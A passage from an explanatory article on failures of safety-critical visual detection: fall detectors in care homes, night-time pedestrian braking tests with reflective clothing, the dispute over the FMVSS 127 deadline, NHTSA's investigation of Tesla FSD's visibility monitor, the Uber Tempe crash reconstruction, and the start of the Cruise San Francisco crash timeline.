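| VideoMAE, CMDFall only | 52.3% | 16.6% |
| VideoMAE, all eight acted datasets | 61.2% | 39.4% |
| VideoMAE, synthetic clips only | 64.2% | 42.3% |
| VideoMAE, acted and synthetic | 65.6% | 41.0% |
| VideoMAE, acted, synthetic and some web accidents | 76.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, no fall training | 67.8% | 29.2% |
| InternVL3.5, no fall training | 68.0% | 31.0% |

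Adding 12,000 synthetic clips to the acted data raised F1 for falls by a modest 4.4 points, and adding the tenth of the web accidents reserved for training raised it by another 10.4 points. The comparison somewhat favours the web videos, because they came from the same source as the test videos. Synthetic clips also help to isolate single factors, such as age. A model trained only on synthetic adults under 65 missed markedly more falls by synthetic children and elderly people.

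Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 are general models that take a video and a written instruction. They matched the specialised model on falls, but in two of the acted datasets they misclassified nearly all fallen people as lying down, an error that would leave a care home without an alarm. The researchers conclude that recognising the fallen state requires task-specific training. A result in their appendix weakens that conclusion: adding definitions of the labels to a basic instruction raised Qwen3-VL's F1 for fallen people from 21.6% to about 45%, slightly above the best VideoMAE version trained without web accidents. The task is also hard in principle, because a two-second clip of someone motionless on the floor may not show how they got there.

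### A ceiling camera in a care home

Developers still present tests on actors as evidence that fall detectors can be used in care. *A new design of a fall detection system integrating landmark identification* (2026) reports that a camera system detected 19 of 20 acted falls, in sessions of two to five minutes, and calls it suitable for elderly care. With only 20 falls, the true detection rate could be as low as 75%, even for actors.

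Developers first built one fall detector using acted falls, and Kamo and colleagues later tested it on real residents. The system uses a depth camera on the ceiling to estimate the positions of 18 points on the body, and raises an alarm when their movement suggests a fall. The camera uses its own infrared light, so it also works at night. Over 6,272 hours, the system detected 39 of the 74 falls, a sensitivity of 52.7%, and 45.3% of its alarms were for real falls.

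After the first four residents had taken part, the developers changed the software to fix problems such as misplaced body points. Sensitivity was 40% before the update and 67.6% after it, but the later falls came from different residents, so the update may not explain the whole increase. The falls came from only six people, so a few who fell in unusual ways could change the result considerably.

### What each error costs

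A missed fall can become a long lie. A false alarm costs a carer a walk to the room, and too many of them lead staff to distrust the system. If residents have f falls a day each, the detector has sensitivity s, and it raises a false alarms per resident per day, then

share of alarms that are real = s × f / (s × f + a).

The figures from Kamo and colleagues imply 47 false alarms in 261 days of recording, so a is 0.18, or one false alarm per resident every five or six days. Their residents fell extraordinarily often, at a rate of about 100 falls a year each. *Robots in Nursing Homes* gives an average of 1.7 falls per person per year. With the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, an ordinary home with 100 residents would have:

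- 170 falls a year, of which the system would detect 90 and miss 80
- one real alarm about every four days
- 18 false alarms a day
- one real alarm in about 75, or 1.3%

The detector is the same in both homes, and the share of its alarms that are real drops from 45% to 1.3% only because falls are rarer. The 1.3% is a rough estimate, since residents who move more steadily might trigger fewer false alarms. The figure of 1.7 falls a year may also omit falls that staff never noticed. If staff everywhere recorded only 28% of falls, as in the Japanese home, the true rate would be about 6 a year and nearly 5% of alarms would be real.

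At five minutes per check, 18 false alarms a day would take an hour and a half of staff time, which a home of that size might accept. Carers who have found nothing wrong dozens of times in a row may stop hurrying, which is more worrying. For half the alarms to be real, the system could raise only about one false alarm per resident every 13 months.

A low false-alarm percentage in the laboratory can still mean many false alarms in daily use. In *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection*, a system that combined a camera with floor sensors raised two false alarms in 80 scripted everyday movements, both when someone lay down quickly. If 100 residents each made 20 such movements a day, that 2.5% rate would produce 50 false alarms daily. The paper does not estimate an hourly rate, because short scripted trials are not enough to calculate one.

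There is little evidence yet that detection improves residents' health. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a systematic review of hospitals and long-term care, found nine studies that counted falls, and only one showed a significant reduction. A detector reacts after someone has fallen, so time spent on the floor would be a fairer measure than the number of falls.

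## Reflective clothing and darkness: tests of automatic braking

Researchers test automatic emergency braking on dummies because real accidents are dangerous and hard to record. Developers train fall detectors on actors for much the same reason. A dummy looks the same in every run unless someone changes its clothes, as IIHS, the road safety institute funded by US car insurers, did in a study it announced in January 2025. Two of the three cars it tested did not slow at all for a dummy with reflective strips on its arms and legs.

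### Four outfits on a dark road

The full study is by Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, a 2023 Mazda CX-5 and a 2023 Subaru Forester. Each car approached a crosswalk at 25 mph (40 km/h) while an adult-sized dummy crossed at a right angle to its path. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- a black sweatshirt and black trousers
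- the same black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints
- a reflective jacket with black trousers
- a white sweatshirt and white trousers

The jacket and the strips were retroreflective, meaning they send light back towards its source and look very bright to a driver behind the headlights. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the strips were arranged much like those on road workers' outfits, which are usually bright orange or yellow rather than black.

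Light towers lit the crosswalk to an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux. Federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The researchers tested every outfit with the cars' low beams on, and ran one extra test using high beams, with the dummy in black and no road lighting. The table shows the average reduction in speed, where 100% means the car stopped in time.

| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White | Black, high beams |
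|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | – |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | – |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | – |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | – |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | – |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

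The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in 2%, which was a single run. This suggests that each car made about 50 runs, or roughly four for each cell of the table, so small differences between cells may be due to chance. Very different sets of runs can also give the same average. An average speed reduction of 40% could mean that the car lost 40% of its speed every time, or that it stopped in two runs out of five and did not slow in the other three.

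### Why brightness does not explain the results

On the unlit road, the CX-5 slowed more for the reflective jacket than for black clothes, as you would expect if dark clothes give too little contrast against a dark road. But brighter clothing didn't always help. The CR-V never slowed for the jacket under any lighting, and on the unlit road it didn't slow for white clothes either.

The reflective strips are the clearest evidence against the guess, because they were added to the same black clothes used in the plain black outfit. At 20 lux, the CX-5 cut its speed by 84% for plain black, and the CR-V cut its speed by 39%. With the strips added, neither car slowed. In every condition where a car had slowed for plain black, it slowed less with the strips.

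Reflective material cannot be the whole problem, since the CX-5 slowed by more than half for the jacket. The position of the strips may matter more. Road workers wear strips on their joints and limbs because drivers quickly recognise the pattern of movement as a person walking. Kidd told IIHS that the moving strips did not have this effect on the braking systems and "probably confounded their sensors". The detector may process one image at a time, which would lose the movement and leave only bright bars. Or the camera may darken its picture to reduce glare from the strips, making the black clothes disappear. The study does not test either idea, and IIHS says it is unclear why the Honda and Mazda systems had trouble with the strips.

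More light did not always help. When the dummy wore white, the CR-V slowed by 95% at 10 lux but by only 62% at 20 lux. A single run without braking may explain much of the drop, because each average covers only four runs and one such run lowers it by 25 points. The CX-5 also did slightly worse with the dummy in white as the road got brighter, but the difference was so small that chance could easily explain it. When the dummy wore black, both cars did better with more road lighting or with high beams.

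No single outfit worked best for both cars. The CX-5 did best with the reflective jacket on the unlit road and with plain black clothing at 20 lux. The CR-V did best with white clothing at both 10 and 20 lux.

The CR-V's results are also surprising because IIHS had rated its night-time pedestrian braking "advanced", one level below the Forester's "superior". IIHS had not rated the CX-5 at night. The dummy in the rating test wears a black shirt and blue trousers, so the test could not have revealed a problem with reflective strips. But clothing does not explain why the CR-V failed to slow for a dummy in black on an unlit road, because the rating test uses similar clothes. The car may have earned its rating partly on easier runs, such as those with high beams.

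Daytime ratings were an even poorer guide. *New ratings address pedestrian crashes* (IIHS, 2019) presented the first ratings of this kind, before IIHS added night tests. The CR-V and the Forester of that time both earned "superior" and the CX-5 earned "advanced", so a buyer who relied on these grades would have expected the CR-V and the Forester to do about equally well. However, the cars in the clothing study were several model years newer, so their systems may have differed from those rated in 2019.

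### What a car's speed reveals about its detector

Several steps must succeed before a car brakes for a pedestrian. The headlights and street lamps must light the person, the camera must record a usable image, and the detector must draw a box with a high enough confidence score. The software may then wait for the same detection in several images, or for a second sensor to confirm it. It must also predict that the person and the car will meet. The tests recorded only the car's speed, so a result of 0% could come from a failure at any of these steps. To find out which step failed, engineers would need the camera images and the candidate boxes with their scores.

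Partial braking does give some information about timing. Suppose that a car brakes with constant force, that it would need a distance D to stop, and that it starts braking at a distance d from the dummy. If it loses a share r of its speed before it reaches the dummy, then

d / D = 1 − (1 − r)².

A car at 25 mph that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs about 7.8 metres to stop. If it has lost only 30% of its speed when it hits the dummy, it began to brake 4.0 metres away, which is 3.8 metres, or about a third of a second, too late. A 30% reduction may therefore come from a system that found the dummy slightly too late, which a faster camera or a lower threshold might fix. A reduction of 0% in every run with the strips suggests a worse failure, because even very late braking would have taken off some speed.

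The cars also have different sensors. Subaru's EyeSight system uses two forward-facing cameras and estimates distance by comparing their views, while Honda and Mazda combine a single camera with radar. A comparison of three models cannot show whether the second camera explains the Forester's results, because the cars also differ in their headlights, software, training images and thresholds. Kidd and Spivey conclude only that existing hardware may be insufficient, or that the detection algorithms may be too brittle to cope with how pedestrians look at night.

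Every run included a dummy, so the study did not measure false alarms. A car that braked at every crosswalk would have received a perfect score. Nothing suggests that the Forester does this, but a full comparison would also need runs past empty crosswalks, signposts and reflective road signs.

Even with these gaps, a whole-vehicle test measures whether the car brakes in time, which image benchmarks do not. A slightly misplaced bounding box does not affect the result if the car still brakes in time, but a detection that comes too late counts as a failure, even if a benchmark would have counted the person as found.

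### Crashes on real roads

Earlier IIHS research found that cars with automatic pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes of all severities, but that the braking had a negligible effect on dark roads. Kidd and Spivey, citing a 2022 study by Cicchino, describe this result more broadly as a reduction in crashes during the day but not at night. In image tests, Li and colleagues also found that darkness raised the miss rate for every group of pedestrians they compared.

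The average of 27% makes the systems look more useful for preventing deaths than they are, because most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of all pedestrian crashes and three-quarters of fatal ones happen in the dark. A system that prevents 40% of crashes in good light and none in the dark would then prevent 27% of all crashes but only 10% of fatal ones.

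Both the crash data and the track tests show that darkness is a serious problem, but they measure different things. On real roads, the driver may also brake, the car may be going much faster than 25 mph, and the pedestrian may be walking along the road instead of across it. The crash figures also cover many models, including older ones, and do not show how much clothing contributes. IIHS does not know how many other cars have trouble with reflective strips, and it says further research should use the safety gear that road workers wear.

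Carmakers have had a reason to improve since then, because IIHS now gives more weight to night-time performance in its ratings. The newest government tests suggest that the problem remains. In a November 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) says that preliminary tests of cars from the 2025 model year led to its concern about low light and high speeds.

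### What the US braking standard requires

No US rule currently requires new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians. Most new cars have automatic emergency braking because 20 carmakers pledged it in 2016, but IIHS explains that the pledge demanded little. Congress ordered a formal standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127). It covers cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds. The table draws on IIHS, NHTSA and National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an account of the rule's legal history.

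| | 2016 pledge | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph, and brake at up to 90 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness, and brake at up to 45 mph |
| Deadline | 2023 for lighter vehicles, 2026 for all | September 2029 for large carmakers, with 2031 proposed |

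The standard requires cars to avoid pedestrians in several test scenarios at increasing speeds. In one scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. NHTSA corrected an error in that scenario in November 2024.

FMVSS 127 tests would probably reveal the failures in plain darkness. At 25 mph on an unlit road, with the dummy in black, the CR-V slowed by an average of only 40% and the CX-5 by 68%, even with high beams. Neither car would reliably pass a test that allows no contact, and the standard's limit is much higher, at 45 mph.

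NHTSA's test would catch the problem with reflective strips only if the dummy wore them, however strict the rest of the test is. The odd results with white clothes appeared only when the researchers varied the outfit and the road lighting together, so the test would have to vary both to find them. Any standard has to fix its test conditions so that carmakers know what to build, but this also lets them tune a system to those conditions, as researchers once tuned pedestrian detectors to the Caltech images. NHTSA could reduce this risk by choosing the dummy's clothes at random from a published list.

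### The dispute over the deadline

When NHTSA announced its automatic braking standard in 2024, its deputy administrator said the technology was "now mature enough to require" in all new cars and light trucks. In November 2026, the agency's new head said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected", and NHTSA proposed delaying the standard by two years. According to Land Line, the agency worried that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles as compliant, which would make those vehicles illegal to sell.

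The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, then sued in January 2025. According to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report published by Boursorama, the group argues that the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology. Its main example is the requirement to avoid a vehicle ahead at 62 mph, which does not involve pedestrians.

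Safety groups oppose the extension. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety points out in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) that the original rule already gave carmakers more than five years and that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. The second point is weak, because a car's automatic braking can satisfy the 2016 pledge even if the car hits every pedestrian at night. The group also finds it odd that the government is delaying this rule while speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also use automatic braking. NHTSA itself estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

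The Forester's results are some evidence for the safety groups, since a mass-market car from 2023 avoided nearly every collision in the dark at 25 mph. Higher speeds are much harder, however. With the same braking force as before, a car at 45 mph needs about 25 metres to stop, over three times as far as at 25 mph. The detector must therefore find a pedestrian who appears less than a third as tall in the image and, if the headlights are the only source of light, is lit roughly a tenth as brightly. The car must also avoid braking for shadows, and NHTSA has asked the public for data on false braking. Keeping the 2029 deadline for pedestrian tests at lower speeds and delaying only the high-speed tests would fit this evidence better than delaying the whole standard.

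NHTSA has only proposed the delay, although it wrote in the headline of its press release that the department "extends" the mandate. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication in the Federal Register to comment. The court agreed in February 2025 to put the carmakers' lawsuit on hold and has not ruled on the standard.

Buyers will also have to wait for information about pedestrian braking that might help them choose a better car. NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian braking to its five-star safety ratings from the 2026 model year, but Insurance Journal (2025) reports that it postponed this to the 2027 model year after a request from carmakers.

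### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Darkness and clothing affect how a person looks to the camera. Sun glare, fog and airborne dust can spoil the whole image, and NHTSA has been investigating crashes of Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD) in such conditions since October 2024. FSD is a driver assistance system that steers and brakes by itself while a human driver supervises. It relies only on cameras; Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021.

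The investigation started with four crashes. In one of them, in November 2023, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Tesla reported that crash to the agency in June 2024.

NHTSA is mainly examining a runtime monitor, a component that checks a model's inputs or outputs while the system is in use. This one should recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) describes crashes in which the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. A warning that late is almost useless, because a driver who has let the car steer needs time to look up, understand the danger and brake.

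Tesla began work on an update to the monitor the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes that NHTSA had identified by March 2026, though not necessarily prevented them. The update would apparently have made no difference in the other six. Tesla has also said publicly that a new way of processing the camera signal eliminates the effect of glare, but NHTSA did not know when the company had released the update or which cars had it.

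On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million cars. It is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related. It is hard to tell from nine crashes how often the system fails, because NHTSA gives no figure for how far these cars have driven with FSD in poor visibility. The true number of crashes may also be higher, since Tesla told investigators that gaps in its data kept it from identifying them consistently. Missed pedestrians do not account for most of the crashes. In several, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

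The investigation was still under way in July 2026. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, relaying a report by Electrek, NHTSA requested 24 sets of information by 12 August, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for not complying. The agency asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". It also asked about a 2024 change that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall.

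Even a perfect monitor of this kind would have missed the failure with reflective strips, because it checks whether the camera has a clear view, and the air on the test track was presumably clear. To catch that failure, a monitor would have to detect that the person in the image looks unlike the people in the training data.

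## A woman pushing a bicycle: the Tempe crash of 2018

The IIHS track tests recorded only each car's speed, so they could not show which step failed when a car did not brake. Investigators of the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, had much better evidence because the car had logged what its sensors detected and how its software interpreted it.

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90, had a self-driving system that Uber was still developing, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

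Uber's system had cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Radar and lidar both work without daylight. The software combined the sensors' data and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".

### What the car recorded

The labels and predictions in this table all refer to Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
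|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Kept going at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path | – |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path | – |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the next lane | – |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path | – |
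| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | – |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator took the steering wheel |

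The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had already slowed slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. A benchmark that counts only correctly labelled people would have recorded a miss for the entire 5.6 seconds before the crash, even though the sensors tracked her throughout.

### How the label determined the path

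To predict an object's path, the software first gave the object a goal based on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of continuing along that lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's previously tracked positions to generate possible paths. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

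Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. This mattered because it takes at least two positions to calculate a velocity:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

The software had only Herzberg's latest position, so it could not detect that she was moving. If she walked at 1.5 metres per second, she covered 6.6 metres between the first detection and when the software identified an emergency. That is more than one and a half lanes, so a continuous record of her positions would have clearly shown that she was crossing.

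Keeping the history might not have been enough by itself. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same long enough to provide a little history, but the software still predicted she would follow the lane. At that walking speed she would have moved less than half a metre sideways in either interval, so the goal probably outweighed the evidence of her movement.

The car had no velocity estimate for Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, so it planned to pass her on the right. She was crossing from its left to its right, and the plan would have worked only if she had stood still.

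Even the correct label might not have saved her, because the software gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that someone would cross elsewhere, but only from their measured movement and only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* makes the stronger claim that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The NTSB is inconsistent on this point. In one passage of its final report, it attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk, while in its analysis it says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to jaywalk.

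Uber expected jaywalking. The company used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for it, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered it. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The central reservation had brick paving that looked like a footpath, which the city replaced with rocks after the crash. Uber had chosen roads where people crossed between junctions, and had left the operator to deal with them.

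### Whether the combination was unfamiliar

The changing labels suggest that the software had trouble classifying a person and a bicycle moving together, perhaps because its training data contained few such examples. That would be a distribution shift, but this explanation is a guess because the NTSB gives no figures for the training data or the confidence scores behind each label.

The woman was pushing the bicycle on her left and the car came from her right, so the bicycle did not hide her. Darkness may have contributed, since she wore a dark coat and the bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. On the video she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, starting with her white shoes. But radar and lidar had both detected her more than three seconds before that, and the NTSB attributes the first label she was given to radar and all the later ones to lidar.

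### Why the car held back its brakes

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking at more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or braking that increased by more than 5 m/s² each second. Engineers call this rate of increase jerk and measure it in m/s³.

In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system did not alert the operator when it began. If the danger remained, the system braked only if it calculated that braking within its limits would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

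Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres, which is a legitimate concern with an experimental system. Not braking hard after the delay is much harder to defend, since a pedestrian is more likely to survive a slower impact. The NTSB concluded that this part of the design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

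### Whether there was time to stop

At 45 mph, a car travels about 20 metres per second. If it brakes at a constant 7 m/s² from the start, its stopping distance is

d = v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 7) = 29 metres.

At its original speed, the car covers 29 metres in about 1.4 seconds, so it must start braking at least that long before it would reach the person. Radar detected Herzberg four seconds before that deadline, but the software recognised the emergency 0.2 seconds after it, too late for this kind of stop.

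The simple calculation overstates how well Uber's system could brake, because its jerk limit meant the system needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted braking of 7 m/s². The next table compares braking under that limit, under the higher limit Uber adopted after the crash, and at the roughly 9 m/s² that police found the car could achieve on that road. The table assumes a steady 45 mph before braking.

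| Braking | Stopping distance | Latest start before impact | Impact speed, braking from 1.5 s | Impact speed, braking from 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² at once | 29 m | 1.4 s | Stops | 18 mph |
| 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 m/s³ (2018) | 42 m | 2.1 s | 29 mph | 35 mph |
| 7 m/s², jerk limit of 20 m/s³ (after the crash) | 32 m | 1.6 s | 12 mph | 24 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | 22 m | 1.1 s | Stops | Stops |

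Under Uber's 2018 braking limits, braking as soon as the software detected the emergency would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, so the one-second delay was not the only problem with the braking. The software's assessment that the collision was unavoidable was true only within those limits. Without them, the brakes could just about have stopped the car, although brakes take a moment to build up force, so there might still have been a slow impact.

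### The braking system Uber switched off

The Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system active, changing Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. The car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

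The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic at night. Its result also looks slightly better than Volvo's specifications allow. Under those specifications, the system could cut speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist, so a car travelling at 44 mph would still be going at least 14 mph. The NTSB does not explain the difference.

A physical test provides better evidence. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, in conditions meant to replicate the crash. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's factory system would therefore probably have prevented Herzberg's death or at least made the impact much less severe. Other manufacturers' systems might not have, since the Honda and Mazda in the IIHS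 tests often failed to slow for a pedestrian in the dark at only 25 mph.

### The operator and the company

With the factory automatic braking off, the operator was effectively the only runtime monitor left. She was watching a television show on her phone. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, the last time from about six seconds to one second before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

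The system relied on the operator to catch its mistakes, but the NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and become worse at catching failures as failures become rarer. She had already completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Improving the software could therefore make its remaining mistakes more dangerous unless the company also worked to keep operators alert.

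Uber had reduced supervision of its operators. Less than five months before the crash, it went from two people in each car to one, while its competitor Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber made the change because a new tablet had simplified the second person's job of recording unusual events. But the second person might also have spotted a hazard or told the operator to put the phone away. Cameras recorded the operators, yet supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. They had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the preceding year, so they should have known the problem was common. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

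The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

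That finding covers the software's design only implicitly, as part of Uber's assessment of risks. This makes some sense, because engineers expect an experimental system to make mistakes and are supposed to arrange other protection. But for anyone designing a detector, the order of blame is less useful than knowing that any of several changes could have prevented the death. An attentive operator or working factory brakes would probably have been enough. Recognising Herzberg's movement three seconds before impact would also have left time to stop, even within Uber's gentle braking limits.

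### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, with two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands would take priority.

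The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second delay, quadrupled the jerk limit and let the system brake hard even when it could not prevent a collision. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, notes that Uber had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash.

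Uber ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the company, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the impact, and would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it, which would have been ample time to stop.

The simulation is weaker evidence than it seems. Uber ran it on a case its engineers had good reason to study closely, and the software included other changes. More importantly, the new version labelled Herzberg correctly, so the result does not show what it would have done if it had still mistaken her for a vehicle or an unknown object, the situation the new path prediction was supposed to handle.

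### Braking for an unidentified object

A car does not need to know what an object is to have a good reason not to hit it. Suppose that p is the probability of a collision if the car keeps going, H is the harm such a collision would do, and F is the harm of a needless stop. If braking would prevent the collision, it is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + H).

If a collision would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop, the car should brake when the probability of a collision exceeds about 0.1%. The label still matters, because hitting a person is far worse than hitting a plastic bag. But uncertainty about whether an object is a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian is no reason to delay braking, since the car must not hit any of them.

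A rule to brake for any object already in the car's path would have triggered too late to prevent the Tempe crash. Herzberg was not even partly in the path until 1.5 seconds before impact. If the car had braked then, under Uber's 2018 limits, it would still have hit her at about 29 mph. The rule also has to cover unidentified objects moving towards the path, so the software must track objects' movement whatever label it gives them.

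The drawback is more false stops. Suppose a car encounters 2,000 harmless objects near its path, such as drifting steam or blowing rubbish, for every real hazard. If it brakes for only 1% of them, it will still make 20 needless stops for each necessary one. A needless stop can be dangerous if another car is following closely. Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say whether unexpected braking caused any of these.

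A false stop does much less harm if the car starts braking early. When Herzberg entered the lane next to the car's, 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away. Steady braking at 2.7 m/s², less than half of Uber's limit, would have stopped it in time. If the object had turned out to be harmless, the car could have released the brakes after losing a little speed. Uber's system instead ignored the uncertain object until only extreme braking could help, then suppressed that braking because it exceeded the limit.

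Uber told investigators that its changes had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph, so at the lower speed it can wait until an object is much closer before deciding whether to brake. The result is weak evidence of how many false stops the same software would make at 45 mph.

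## A pedestrian on the ground: the San Francisco crash of 2023

Uber's software in Tempe ignored an object it could not identify. Five and a half years later, another car threw a woman into the lane of a driverless taxi in San Francisco. The taxi's software could not identify her either, but it did brake, though only a quarter of a second before hitting her. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath.

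The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. Cruise described the software fault to NHTSA in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). It also hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the crash from the car's data, and published a redacted version of that analysis together with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024), an outside safety engineer, reviewed the same material in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and judged the car's design more harshly.

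### From the crosswalk to the final stop

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the intersection against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her to the right before its driver fled.

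| Seconds from impact | The pedestrian | The Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Walking on the pavement | Detected her and began tracking |
| −7.9 | Stepped into the crosswalk | About 5.5 mph, speeding up |
| −5.3 | Left the Cruise car's lane | About 13.5 mph, speeding up |
| −2.9 | Struck by the Nissan at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | On the Nissan | Lost track of her for the first time |
| −0.78 | Landed face down in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph, 21.5 feet away |
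| −0.3 | On the ground | Labelled her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | On the ground | Began to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
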